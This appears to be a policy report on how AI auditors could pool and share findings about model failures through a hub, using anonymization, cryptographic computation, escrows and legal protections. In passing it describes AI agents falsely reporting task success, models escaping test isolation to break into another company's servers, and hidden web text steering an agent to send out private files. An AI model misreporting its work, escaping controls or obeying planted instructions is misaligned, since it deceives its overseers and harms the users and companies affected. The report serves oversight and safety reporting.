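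There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Longpre and colleagues asked security researchers to use prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. The researchers' feedback led to clearer terms and more "unknown" options, but nobody measured how well the finished system worked. At launch, only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

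One way to report a weakness is through security experts at Carnegie Mellon University, who can check whether other companies' products share it and arrange for those companies to be told. Carnegie Mellon's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* says that people who report weaknesses rarely do this cross-company check themselves. A hub for auditors would do similar work, but with findings that clients want to keep confidential.

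### Removing the client from a record

NASA's analysts de-identify pilots' reports, but they have far more pilots to hide each reporter among.

Suppose Auditor A writes: "On March 20, Developer V's new coding agent replied 'Shipped and sparkling!' after its deployment tool timed out. This happened in 4 of 100 trials." A hub could de-identify the report in five steps:

1. *Remove names.* The hub deletes the names of the developer and the model. It also deletes Auditor A's name, because the public may know who A's clients are.
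2. *Coarsen dates and descriptions.* "March 20" becomes "the first half of 2026". "4 of 100" becomes "under 5%", because the exact figure might also appear in a document that V publishes about the model.
3. *Rewrite the text.* "Shipped and sparkling!" becomes "the model reported success", since people who use V's agent might recognize its style.
4. *Delay release.* The public knows roughly when Transluce is working at OpenAI, so a report published the week after Transluce finishes would be easy to trace. Publishing reports in batches twice a year would make the timing less revealing.
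5. *Suppress rare combinations.* If the remaining details still fit only one or two companies, the hub removes another detail or leaves out the whole record.

The last step matters because common details can be rare in combination. By one estimate, about 87% of people in the US have a unique combination of ZIP code, gender and date of birth.

Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed *k-anonymity* as a test for this problem in 1998. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record matches at least k − 1 others on all the details that outsiders could use to identify someone. With k = 3, each record matches at least two others. A hub should count companies instead of records, because three reports about V's model could match one another and still identify V.

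### An example with five developers

Suppose the auditors of five developers each run the time-out test and send the hub the result. Anyone can look up the model types and release months, but the results are confidential.

| Developer | Model type | Released in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | Coding agent | March | Failed |
| W | Coding agent | February | Passed |
| X | Chat assistant | March | Failed |
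| Y | Coding agent | May | Failed |
| Z | Chat assistant | August | Failed |

If the hub publishes "coding agent, released in March, failed", only developer V fits. The next table shows what happens as the hub makes the details less specific. The last column gives the number of the five results that the hub could publish at each level of detail if at least three developers had to fit each result.

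| Details in the published records | Developers that fit V's record | Results the hub could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Type and month | V | 0 |
| Month only | V, X | 0 |
| Type and quarter | V, W | 0 |
| Type and half-year | V, W, Y | 3 |
| Quarter only | V, W, X | 3 |
| Neither type nor date | All five | 5 |

Now suppose the failure comes from a software library that all five developers use. An update on March 1 introduced the fault, and each model still uses the library version that was current when the model was released. With the exact release months, analysts could see that the only model released before the update passed and the four released afterwards failed. Five results wouldn't prove that the update caused the failures, but they would give analysts a reason to investigate it.

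The coarser versions hide this clue. If the hub gave only type and half-year, it could publish two failures and one pass, all labeled "coding agent, first half of 2026", and nobody could tell that the passing model came out first. The hub would have to leave out both chat assistants, so analysts couldn't compare the two types either. If it gave neither detail, it could publish all five results, but readers would learn only that four of the five models failed.

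The hub also couldn't safely publish one version for people who study dates and another for people who study model types. If readers could match the two versions of V's record, perhaps by its failure rate, only V and W would fit both.

Even the versions that meet the three-developer rule let rivals subtract their own results. W, whose model passed, would see two failures and one pass among the coding agents and know that V and Y had failed. If W announced its result to customers, everyone else could work this out too. If W had also failed, the published group would contain three failures, and readers would know that V had failed without identifying its record.

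If 200 hospital groups used appointment chatbots, by contrast, a hub could publish the month and system type in each record, and every record would probably still fit many of them. Adding random noise to the results, as differential privacy does, could also help when there are many organizations, but enough noise to protect one of five developers would probably hide the failure pattern too.

### What language models can work out from the text

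Unlike table entries such as release date and model type, a written description can contain clues that nobody thought to remove. AI agents are now good at finding these clues. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 synthetic interviews based on public facts about real people, removed the direct identifiers, and asked agents to name the people. The five best set-ups, all with web search, named the right person about 48% of the time. Three models identified 15% to 28% of the people without searching.

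Wen and Li then tried several ways of protecting 143 interviews that at least one agent had solved. The last column gives the likely drawback of using each method on audit reports.

| Protection | Average accuracy of 12 set-ups | What an auditors' pool would lose |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 75.1% | Nothing |
| Mask names of people, places and organizations | 62.0% | Very little |
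| Mask names and paraphrase | 45.9% | The model's exact words |
| Remove phrases likely to identify the person | 35.1% | Unusual details, which may explain the failure |
| Replace true details with false ones | 34.2% | Confidence that the record is accurate |

Masking names was not enough, since at least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of these interviews. False details worked better, but some agents dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors. Telling the agents not to identify anyone cut accuracy to 21.6%, but a hub can't control what outsiders tell their agents.

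Language models can also identify companies from anonymized text. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) anonymized transcripts of companies' earnings calls. After standard masking, a small OpenAI model from 2024 could still name 66.88% of the companies. After another language model had repeatedly rewritten the transcripts, the OpenAI model could name only 9.04%. However, the anonymized text was much less useful for economic analysis, especially without its numbers and the names of objects. Audit reports would probably become less useful too, because auditors need failure rates and the names of software components.

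Another study found a smaller loss of information. William Mullins of UC San Diego and co-workers had a language model rewrite financial news until a second model couldn't recognize the company. According to a seminar abstract from the Universidad de Chile, the original and rewritten articles agreed in sentiment more than 90% of the time. But sentiment is a broad measure, and a rewritten audit report might still convey that a failure was serious while losing the clue to its cause.

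We can't tell from either kind of study how often agents could identify an AI developer from an audit report. The people in Wen and Li's study had put a lot about themselves online, which made them easier to find than most people. But leading developers also publish a lot about their models, and an agent would have only a few developers to choose from. If there were five, a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

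It will also be possible to use better models to analyze old records. On the 143 interviews, accuracy rose from 42% for GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, to 95% for the best setup of GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026. A hub can't recall a record that people have already copied, so it should leave a wide margin of safety.

Wrong guesses can cause harm too. When agents had the right person in their search results but chose someone else, they usually named a specific person unconnected to the interview. A vague record could similarly lead people to blame a developer whose model had passed. Before publishing a record, the hub could ask several agents with web search to identify the client, then rewrite or withhold the record if any of them succeeded or if they all suspected the same wrong company.

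### When the test gives the client away

Careful rewriting won't protect a client if the record includes a working test. Suppose only V's model has the time-out fault, and the hub publishes Auditor A's script without a name, date or model type. An outsider then runs the script 500 times on each of the five public models. If V's model fails 4% of the time and the others fail 0.4% of the time, the outsider can expect about 20 failures from V's model and 2 from each of the others. A precise description may be just as revealing, since a coding agent could turn it into a script.

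Aviation doesn't have this problem, since nobody can find out which pilot misread a chart by asking every pilot to fly the route again.

The test reveals much less if all five models fail at similar rates, because the results don't show whose audit led to the record. The test also requires access to the system. Outsiders can't run the script on an unreleased model, though they could run it as soon as the model came out and compare the result with old records. They also can't test an insurer's internal agent. Patients can talk to a hospital's public chatbot, but they normally can't make its booking tool time out.

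The simplest remedy is to withhold the test and publish only a general description, but then other auditors can't confirm that they have seen the same failure or swap components to find its cause. The hub could run the test for them, but it would need skilled staff and access to many models. Wen and Li, who haven't released their own data because others could misuse it, plan a similar hosted service for researchers, with access controls and safeguards against revealing anyone's identity.

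Another option is to give the test only to a vetted group, much as MITRE gives incident data to trusted contributors. This would keep it from most attackers and journalists, but not from the auditors of V's rivals, who could run it on V's public model and learn that V had the fault. Confidentiality rules could forbid these auditors to tell their clients, but would be hard to enforce if a client later seemed to know about the fault. A closed group would also keep out independent researchers who might notice mistakes.

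The hub could instead wait until the developer has fixed the fault, so that the test no longer singles out the current model. Other companies would get the test later, and some faults have no quick fix. Outsiders might still be able to run the test on older versions that the developer keeps available. If the developer has released the model's weights for download, people will have copies of the faulty version indefinitely.

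### What a hub could publish without a name

Anomalies that most leading models share are the safest to publish, since even a working test doesn't point to one client. The hub could include the test after giving developers time to protect their users. It could also publish faults in products that many similar companies use, such as the hospital's appointment chatbot, if outsiders can't trigger them and the hub describes them in an invented setting. Broad yearly counts are usually safe when they cover enough companies.

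If an anomaly affects only one developer's public model, the hub could publish a broad category but not a test or a precise description. It should generally keep anomalies in unreleased models private, because outsiders could run the test once those models are released. Some anomalies depend on a feature or training method that only one company is known to use, so any useful description would identify the company. The hub would then have to either get that company's permission to publish the record or keep it private.

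## Can auditors match findings without revealing them?

Auditors who can't publish a finding may still be able to compare it privately with other auditors' findings. Cryptographic methods can let them add up their counts, or learn which findings they have in common, without revealing individual counts or unmatched findings. Organizations already use such methods, mostly to add up numbers. Matching model failures is harder because most methods work only if two auditors describe the same failure in exactly the same way. Auditors would also need their clients' permission.

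### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The simplest kind splits each number into random pieces, called shares.

Suppose Auditors A, B and C found 4, 0 and 7 serious anomalies this quarter and want to know only the total. They count as if on a clock with 100 hours, where 0 follows 99, so 104 becomes 4. Each auditor splits its count into three shares, picking two at random and choosing the third so that all three add up to its count on the clock. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other auditors.

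| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Sum | On the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 61 | 27 | 16 | 104 | 4 |
| B's count | 35 | 90 | 75 | 200 | 0 |
| C's count | 12 | 48 | 47 | 107 | 7 |

Each auditor then adds up the shares it holds and announces the result. A gets 108, or 8 on the clock, B gets 65 and C gets 38. Adding 8, 65 and 38 gives 111, which is 11 on the clock, the correct total.

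A has seen only the number 35 from B, and B could have sent that number whatever its count was. A can subtract its own 4 from the total of 11 to learn that B and C found 7 between them, but it can't tell how many each found.

The same technique works for other statistics. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2011) proposed using it to compute averages, variances and covariances, so that financial institutions could measure their combined risk without revealing their own positions. For AI auditors, the most useful statistics would probably be the total number of trials and the total number of failures. From these, a hub could learn the overall rate at which models report success after a time-out, without seeing any auditor's own figures.

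Multiparty computation is already in practical use. Future of Privacy Forum's *Secure MPC Webinar Notes* (2019) list a 2008 sugar beet auction and a 2014 tax fraud project in Estonia as examples. The browser Firefox now uses it to collect usage data, according to Divvi Up's *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here*.

### Wages in Boston and losses from cyberattacks

The best-documented project began with a problem much like the auditors'. In 2013, Boston wanted to measure pay gaps, and local employers promised to help. But the employers worried about the legal and commercial risks of handing over payroll data, and the organizations asked to hold the data worried about lawsuits (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024, in *PETs in Practice*).

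*BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* explains how Boston University can add up employers' pay data without seeing any one employer's totals. Each employer adds huge random numbers to its pay totals, then sends the disguised totals to the university and the random numbers to another organization. That organization adds up the random numbers from all employers. The university subtracts that sum from the sum of the disguised totals to get the true total.

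Lapets, Jansen and colleagues report in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* that the 2017 study covered 166,705 employees at 114 companies. For every dollar white men earned, white women earned 75 cents and Black women earned 52. The 2025 round covered 125,000 employees at 101 organizations. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that the gender gap fell from 21 cents to 12 in two years, while the racial gap grew from 27 cents to 31.

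Getting from the idea to the first round took two years. The computing was cheap, and upkeep has cost little. Most of the effort went into explaining the method to employers and making it work with an ordinary web browser and spreadsheet. The university also provided its engineers at a reduced price, so another group might pay more. Himmelsbach and colleagues say the organizers must settle every question before a round begins, because they can't change the analysis halfway through. This would limit auditors more, because they often don't know at the start what they are looking for.

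MIT researchers built a similar system, SCRAM, for companies that had suffered cyberattacks. It uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. Nobody can read the result until every company uses its own key to help decrypt it, as Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* explains. In the first run, seven large companies contributed data on 50 incidents, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. Three kinds of security failure had each cost the group more than $1 million. In one of them, attackers communicated through unauthorized ports, although every company said it had blocked such ports.

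A larger run combined data from 25 members of an organization for sharing security information. *Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, reports that the members had four significant incidents in two and a half years, which cost $580,000 in total. The companies attributed the largest share of that loss to weak employee skills. Four incidents are too few to establish which defenses matter most, but each company got a formula for comparing its defenses with the average.

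Both projects had trouble with bad data. If Auditor C types 70 instead of 7, the total becomes 74, and nobody can look through the inputs to find the mistake. In Boston, a company that notices its own error can resubmit while the round is open. Lapets and colleagues warn that recovery is otherwise often impossible. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that SCRAM's first run also suffered because one company had formatted its data incorrectly. This may be why Reynolds and colleagues count six companies in that run, not seven.

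Software can reject some errors, such as a negative count or one above an agreed maximum. But cryptography cannot establish that C really found 7 anomalies, or that it looked for them properly, so the pool would need someone to inspect a sample of auditors' records, with the clients' consent.

### What the total gives away

If only A and B had taken part, the total would have been 4. A would have subtracted its own 4 and learned that B had found none. Better encryption can't prevent this, because A needs only the total and its own count. With three auditors, B and C could work out A's count by telling each other theirs. A total of zero would reveal that every auditor had found none.

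Adding members does less to hide individual findings than we might expect if most members have nothing to report. In SCRAM's larger run, only three of the 25 companies had losses. According to the published ranges, two lost between $50,000 and $500,000 each, and the third lost between $5,000 and $50,000. Since the three lost $580,000 together, at least one must have lost $265,000 or more. Either of the two bigger losers could subtract its own loss from the total and narrow the other's to a $45,000 range. The smallest loser could work out exactly how much the other two had lost together.

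*Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis by Magrefty, demonstrates the problem more generally and finds that existing privacy methods work poorly for groups this small. It proposes two alternatives. One clusters similar values and publishes only a summary of each cluster, and the other has companies answer yes-or-no questions with some of the answers randomized.

AI auditors could also program the system to withhold a total unless at least five of them had something to report. A refusal would still reveal that fewer than five did, but a total would reveal much more. The auditors should also avoid computing totals for two nearly identical groups. If ten auditors publish one total and nine of them publish another for the same period, anyone can subtract to get the tenth auditor's count.

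### Finding what two lists have in common

The auditors can't tell from a total of 11 whether they saw the same failure 11 times or 11 different failures. To find out, they could use private set intersection, a form of multiparty computation that reveals only the items two lists share.

Suppose auditors have a catalog of 10,000 anomaly types, in which code 4172 means "reports success after a tool times out". Auditor A has seven codes on its list, Auditor B has four, and 4172 is the only code on both. Each should learn that they share 4172, but nothing about the other's remaining codes.

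A and B could find matches by swapping hashes of their codes, but this wouldn't keep their other findings secret. A hash function turns any input into a string of characters that can't practically be reversed, and equal codes produce equal strings. B can get around this by hashing all 10,000 codes, which takes well under a second on a laptop, and seeing which results are on A's list. Adding the model's name to each code wouldn't help much, because 10,000 codes and 100 models make only a million combinations. Mixing a password into the hash would keep outsiders from doing this, but B still could, because it has to know the password too.

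A better method gives each auditor a secret number. The example below uses tiny numbers to show how it works.

1. A and B use a public rule to turn each code into a number. Say that 4172 becomes 4.
2. A's secret is 3, so A raises 4 to the power of 3 and gets 64. It divides by 23 and keeps the remainder, 18. B's secret is 5, so B raises 4 to the power of 5, gets 1,024 and keeps the remainder, 12.
3. They swap results. B raises 18 to the power of 5 and A raises 12 to the power of 3, and each again keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. Both get 3.
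4. They compare these final numbers. A match means that they started with the same code.

Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work out the secrets. B can no longer test guesses alone, because it would need A's secret to process each one.

But B can add guesses to its list. If it enters all 10,000 codes, it will learn everything on A's list. The auditors would therefore need to limit the length of lists and penalize any auditor that enters failures it hasn't found.

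A match also reveals sensitive information. For example, if everyone knows that B has only one client, A learns from the match that this client's model has the fault. Private set intersection protects only the findings that don't match. The auditors could have the result go only to a hub, which would ask both clients for permission before introducing their auditors.

Ten auditors comparing their lists in pairs would have to make 45 separate comparisons. Comparing all ten lists at once would find only failures that every auditor had seen. Cryptographers have designed systems that reveal any item appearing on at least a chosen number of lists, which is closer to what a larger pool needs.

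### Describing the same failure in the same way

These methods find no match if A enters "false success after time-out" and B enters "claims completion despite tool error" for the same failure, because the two phrases produce unrelated numbers. Auditors have three main ways to deal with this, but no published study appears to have measured how often any of them would fail with audit findings, so the error rates below are illustrations.

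*Fixed codes* give auditors a standard list of labels for their findings, like the dictionary that drug regulators use for side effects. If each auditor picks the standard code for a failure 80% of the time and their mistakes rarely coincide, two auditors will choose the same code only about 64% of the time. Broader codes are easier to agree on but produce more accidental matches. Suppose two auditors each have five findings, and none of one auditor's findings are related to the other's. With 50 equally common codes, their lists have a 42% chance of sharing at least one code. With 5,000 codes, the chance is about 0.5%.

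*Shared tests* avoid the wording problem. Both auditors run the same script, and they have a match if both models fail it. But a model that fails 4% of the time will pass all of 20 trials 44% of the time. If auditors run 100 trials and count two or more failures as a positive result, they would miss this model only 9% of the time. They would also wrongly flag a model that fails 0.4% of the time in about 6% of audits. The bigger drawback is that somebody has to write and share the test first, and a working test can identify the client.

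*Approximate matching* could handle findings that nobody has named yet. A language model can turn each description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and auditors could compare the lists inside a multiparty computation. But even a low error rate could produce many false matches, because there are so many pairs to compare. If 30 auditors have 10 findings each, there are 43,500 pairs of findings from different auditors. A method that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs would produce about 435 false matches, probably far more than the real ones. Requiring closer similarity would remove some of these, but also some real matches.

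Approximate matching also compares only symptoms, so it would miss many failures that look different but share a cause, like those Nogueira and colleagues found.

Auditors could first compare fixed codes, which reveals little, and then share a test only with the auditors whose codes matched. If the test didn't reproduce the failure, they would drop the match. This would remove many false matches while keeping most tests private, but it couldn't recover matches that the codes had missed.

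### Sealing a finding until someone matches it

An auditor may not want to be the first to tell the hub about a failure, because if nobody else has seen it, the auditor may upset its client for nothing. Ayres and Unkovic, in *Information Escrows*, call this the first-mover disadvantage. In an information escrow, an intermediary keeps a report sealed and passes it on only when a set condition is met. One of their examples is a sexual harassment complaint that goes to the authorities only if someone else complains about the same person.

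The nonprofit Callisto runs a service like this for survivors of sexual assault. Callisto's *connecting survivors* explains that the user enters something that identifies the perpetrator, such as a phone number, email address or social media account. Tech Matters' *Breaking the Silence* adds that Callisto accepts about a dozen kinds of identifier and keeps the information encrypted until there is a match. Callisto then offers the survivors confidential legal advice. The service has been open to every US college since fall 2023, and Callisto's *Our Impact* reports users in 49 states and some matches among three or more survivors.

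An earlier version ran at 13 universities. Survivors who visited its website were five times as likely to report the crime as those who didn't, according to *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018). The average time before reporting fell from 11 months to 4. These figures are encouraging, but the survivors who visited the website may have been more likely to report anyway.

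Matching is harder for auditors than for Callisto. Two people who know the same phone number will type the same digits, but a model failure has no such identifier, so two auditors may describe the same failure differently.

Arun and colleagues designed an escrow that doesn't depend on trusting one organization. Several independent operators each hold shares of every report, and a minority of them can't read anything, even if they work together. Each person who files a report also chooses how many matching reports the system needs before it reveals theirs. If three people accuse the same person and choose thresholds of 2, 3 and 5, the system reveals nothing. The third person's threshold isn't met, and without that report there are only two, which is too few for the second person. If a fourth person then files a report with a threshold of 3, the system reveals the reports with thresholds of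 2, 3 and 3 but keeps the one with a threshold of 5 sealed.

AI auditors could use this flexibility, but requiring more matching reports would keep more findings sealed. In the earlier example of an anomaly with a one-in-ten chance of appearing in each of 30 engagements, the pool had an 82% chance of seeing it at least twice. That chance falls to 59% for at least three times and 18% for at least five. An escrow is therefore a poor place to report an urgent danger, because the report might stay sealed if only one auditor had found it.

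People may also file invented reports with an escrow to see what they match. For example, a developer could ask a friendly auditor to report a made-up failure in its model to find out whether another auditor had reported a real one. Arun and colleagues discourage this by tying each report to a verified identity, which the system reveals when the report matches. An earlier cryptographic prototype from Callisto lacked this protection, so an attacker who broke into its database could have checked how many reports named a particular person.

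An AI hub could also verify reports, because audit findings are easier to check than allegations of assault. Each auditor could file a sealed copy of its test results with its report. After a match, the hub would open both copies and rerun the tests before telling either auditor about the other. This would also catch honest false matches, which might otherwise expose two clients' unrelated failures.

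No design can protect the data if enough of its operators collude. In the original Boston study, the university and the women's workforce council could have recovered companies' data by working together. Himmelsbach and colleagues argue that they wouldn't do so, because both depend on their reputations and could face legal liability. Auditors would do better to choose several operators with conflicting interests, such as a university, a consumer group and an association of AI developers.

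Even the timing of a report can be a clue. If a developer knows that an auditor joined the escrow the day after a bad test, it can guess that the auditor joined to report the result. Arun and colleagues recommend that people register long before they have anything to report, and that operators file meaningless reports at random times to hide the real ones.

### Secure hardware and added noise

Multiparty computation is slow for complicated tasks, such as using a language model to judge whether two logs show the same fault, so secure hardware would be more practical. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes a secure enclave, a chip with a secret key built in during manufacturing. Auditors can encrypt their logs so that only that chip can read them. The chip also produces a fingerprint of the software it is running, so auditors can check the program before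 they send anything.

OpenMined argues that this can replace a trusted intermediary, which is hard to find because organizations that understand an industry well often have interests in it.

Auditors who used an enclave would still have to trust the chip's maker and keep attackers away from the machine. In 2018 researchers extracted secrets from Intel's enclaves with an attack called Foreshadow, and others have since broken newer designs. The fingerprint only shows which program is running, so someone still has to make sure that the program doesn't leak the logs in its answer. Arun and colleagues suggest that each operator of an escrow run its part of the system inside an enclave as a second line of defense.

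Both multiparty computation and secure hardware protect the inputs, but neither limits what people can work out from the answer. Differential privacy does this by adding random noise to the answer. It requires that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

M is the noisy calculation. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

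Suppose the three auditors want to publish their total of 11 with ε = 1 and δ = 0. If they only want to hide whether any single report is in the total, a standard kind of noise will be within 3 of zero 95% of the time. They might publish 9 or 13, which is still useful. But if they want to hide everything one auditor contributed, and each may report up to 10 anomalies, the noise must be ten times as large, and the published number could easily be 35 or −10. With 300 auditors and a total of 1,100, the same noise would hardly matter.

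Each new statistic also reveals a little more. If the auditors published two totals, each with ε = 1, the overall limit would be ε = 2.

Massachusetts combines noise with encryption in a statewide version of the Boston study. Mayank Varia, who led the cryptographic work, says in Boston University's *How BU’s Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable* that the results are still very accurate. Varia estimates that 30 to 40% of companies took part in the first run, so the missing companies may have affected the results more than the noise did.

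Financial auditors have also tried differential privacy on their clients' files. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, September 2026) describes 90 tasks for testing whether AI agents can do audit work. The researchers were authorized to use the client data and had a language model extract figures from past audits. They then used 36 calculations with added noise to produce general statistics, such as typical financial ratios, which helped them invent six realistic companies.

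The best of 11 models, Claude Opus 5.5, fully passed a task 69% of the time, but it passed all eight attempts on only 44% of tasks. Agents sometimes wrote up a procedure even though the required records were missing, which resembles the time-out failure. Huang and colleagues used confidential files to build a public test that exposed a weakness in AI models.

Their guarantee has ε of about 3.65, which means that including one audit can make a result up to about 38 times as likely. In the worst case, someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular audit was in the data could become 97% sure. The actual risk is probably much lower. However, the guarantee covers only a single audit, so it would be weaker for a client with several years of audits in the data.

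AI auditors could use the same approach to build realistic test scenarios, such as an invented hospital with typical patterns of bookings and tool errors. But it wouldn't help them share a strange failure that only one auditor had seen, because differential privacy is designed to hide anything that appears in only one record.

### Does an encrypted input count as disclosure?

Auditor A may have promised its client not to disclose confidential information. No court appears to have decided whether A would break that promise by sending B a secret share of its count, such as the number 27.

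A could argue that it has disclosed nothing, because 27 is a random number that B was just as likely to receive whatever A had found. Boston's employers relied on a similar idea, since the system hid their payroll figures from everyone else. A could also cite US export rules, which generally don't count sending unclassified technical data abroad as an export if it is properly encrypted from end to end, and the EU ruling that coded data may not be personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone.

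The client could reply that A *used* its information, even if B couldn't read it. OpenAI's terms restrict use as well as disclosure, and so does US trade-secret law. Encryption doesn't always remove legal duties. The US health department said in 2016 that a cloud company storing encrypted patient records is bound by HIPAA even if it doesn't have the key.

The client has an even better argument that the result is a disclosure, because A sends its shares so that the group can learn something from them. A total for 50 auditors reveals almost nothing about A's client, but a result showing that A and B both found code 4172 reveals something to B about the client's model, however well the system encrypted the message.

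A cautious auditor should therefore assume it needs permission, at least under terms like OpenAI's. The cryptography may make permission easier to get, because the client can see exactly what the computation will reveal. The contract could say: "The Auditor may enter the number and type of Anomalies into a joint computation with at least nine other auditors, if the computation reveals only totals to which at least five of them have contributed an Anomaly." The client could approve matching separately, and might ask that a match go only to the hub until the client agrees to an introduction.

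## What legal protection would an auditor need?

An auditor that reports a failure in a client's model to a hub needs protection from the client and from third parties who want to see the report or object to its contents. The client can provide most of the protection against itself by permitting the report in its contract with the auditor. Protection against third parties usually requires a law, and no current US law provides it for most AI failures.

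Suppose Auditor B tells the hub about the hospital chatbot's false booking confirmations. Three months later, a patient sues the hospital group because the chatbot never booked her scan and doctors found her tumor late.

### What could follow from one report

| Legal problem | Who might cause it | Protection that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The hospital group | Consent, or immunity that overrides the contract |
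| Trade-secret claim | The hospital group or the model's developer | Consent, or immunity |
| Defamation claim | A company that the report wrongly blames | Immunity for reports made in good faith |
| Subpoena for the hub's records | The patient's lawyer | Evidentiary privilege |
| Public-records request | A journalist or rival, if a government agency holds the report | Exemption from disclosure |
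| Claim that someone knew of the danger and did too little | The patient | Immunity for B and the hub |
| Fine for the fault that the report revealed | A regulator | Reduced penalties for the hospital group |

Of these protections, only immunity ends a lawsuit. An evidentiary privilege keeps a document out of the case, which continues. An exemption from disclosure lets an agency refuse a public-records request for a document, but a court may still order the agency to hand it over. With reduced penalties, a client that admits a fault is still responsible for it but is punished less.

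B already has some protection against defamation claims. Truth is a defense, and many US states protect good-faith statements between people who share an interest in the subject. The riskiest part of the report is what it says about the cause. If B writes that a software library drops error messages, and the hospital group's own code turns out to be at fault, the library's maker has reason to complain. B can lower this risk by reporting its test results as facts and the likely cause as a guess.

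A claim based on what an auditor knew is harder to avoid. In many states, a company that takes on safety work for someone else can be liable to people injured because it did that work carelessly. The patient might therefore sue B, or even the hub, for not warning anyone sooner. The hospital group has more to fear from a dated record of what it knew.

### What CISA 2015 covers

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) is the closest thing the US has to a general law for sharing reports between competitors. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with one another or with the government, for a cybersecurity purpose. An indicator is information needed to describe a threat, such as an attacker's address, a method of getting past a security control, or a security vulnerability. A defensive measure, such as a filter, detects or blocks the threat.

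Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat, or use software that does so. A bank that shares a malicious email would keep the sender's address and delete the name of the customer who received it.

A company that follows these rules gets several protections:

- Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits against it for sharing or receiving the information. To get this protection when it shares with the federal government, it generally has to use a process run by the Department of Homeland Security.
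- The exchange doesn't violate federal antitrust law.
- Information that it gives the federal government is exempt from federal and state public-records laws, and giving it doesn't waive trade-secret protection or any legal privilege.
- Regulators can't use that information to take action against the company's lawful activities.
- Receiving an indicator doesn't create a duty under the act to warn anyone or act on it.

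The act has two gaps that would matter to auditors even if it covered every kind of AI failure. It creates no privilege for information that companies share only with each other, so the patient's lawyer could still subpoena a private hub. It also provides that it does not supersede private contracts or abrogate trade-secret rights, so a client could argue that its nondisclosure agreement still binds the auditor. The auditor could answer that the act requires courts to dismiss suits over sharing it authorizes. No court appears to have settled the question, so a careful auditor would get the client's consent.

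Most anomalies fall outside the act because it protects information systems from unauthorized interference, not people from unreliable models.

| Anomaly | Does the act probably cover a report of it? |
|---|---|
| A model escapes a test and breaks into another company's servers | Yes |
| Hidden text on a web page makes an agent send out private files | Yes |
| A prompt gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent | Unclear, because the safeguard protects people, not a computer system |
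| A chatbot confirms an appointment it never booked | No |
| A hiring model favors men | No |

The case in the top row has already happened. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models got past isolation controls during internal tests in July 2026 and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The act is also about to expire. Congress gave it a ten-year term, and it has lapsed twice since that term ended (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The first lapse lasted about six weeks from October 1, 2025, and the second lasted a few days around the end of January 2026. A law of September 2, 2026 moved the expiry date to December 11. Business groups want a ten-year renewal, but *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing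 law* (Starks, 2026) describes a standoff of more than a year. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech. Congress does not appear to have passed a long renewal by early December.

Companies keep the act's protection for information they shared while it was in force, but a hub that relied on the act would have to consider closing every time Congress missed a deadline to renew it. Legal protection also does not guarantee that companies will share, since the government's automated sharing program lost most of its participants while the act was in force.

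### The privilege that hospitals get

An injured person's lawyer may want the report, a problem that CISA 2015 leaves open and the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 addresses. A hospital collects reports of errors and near misses in a dedicated internal system and sends them to a patient safety organization, which the federal government has listed after checking that it meets certain conditions. The organization must work with more than one health care provider and can't be a health insurer. It compares reports from its members and advises them on how to prevent similar errors.

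The reports and the organization's analysis become "patient safety work product". Lawyers generally can't obtain them by subpoena or use them in court, and public-records laws don't cover them. The exceptions include one for evidence of a crime. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly reveals identifiable work product can be fined.

The privilege doesn't cover patients' medical records or anything else that exists separately from the reporting system. A patient can still find out what happened to her, but not what the hospital told the safety organization about it.

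Courts have disagreed about where that line falls. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's highest court ruled that a hospital couldn't use the privilege to withhold incident reports that state law required it to keep. Florida's highest court reached a similar result in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), relying partly on patients' right under the state constitution to see records of medical errors. A federal appeals court read the privilege more broadly in *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024), rejecting a lower court's view that the privilege protects only documents created solely for a safety organization.

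AI auditors would face the Kentucky problem as governments required more reporting. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. If an AI privilege had the same limits, a developer couldn't hide a required report by also sending it to the hub. That limit seems right, but it means the privilege would be weakest for the most serious failures.

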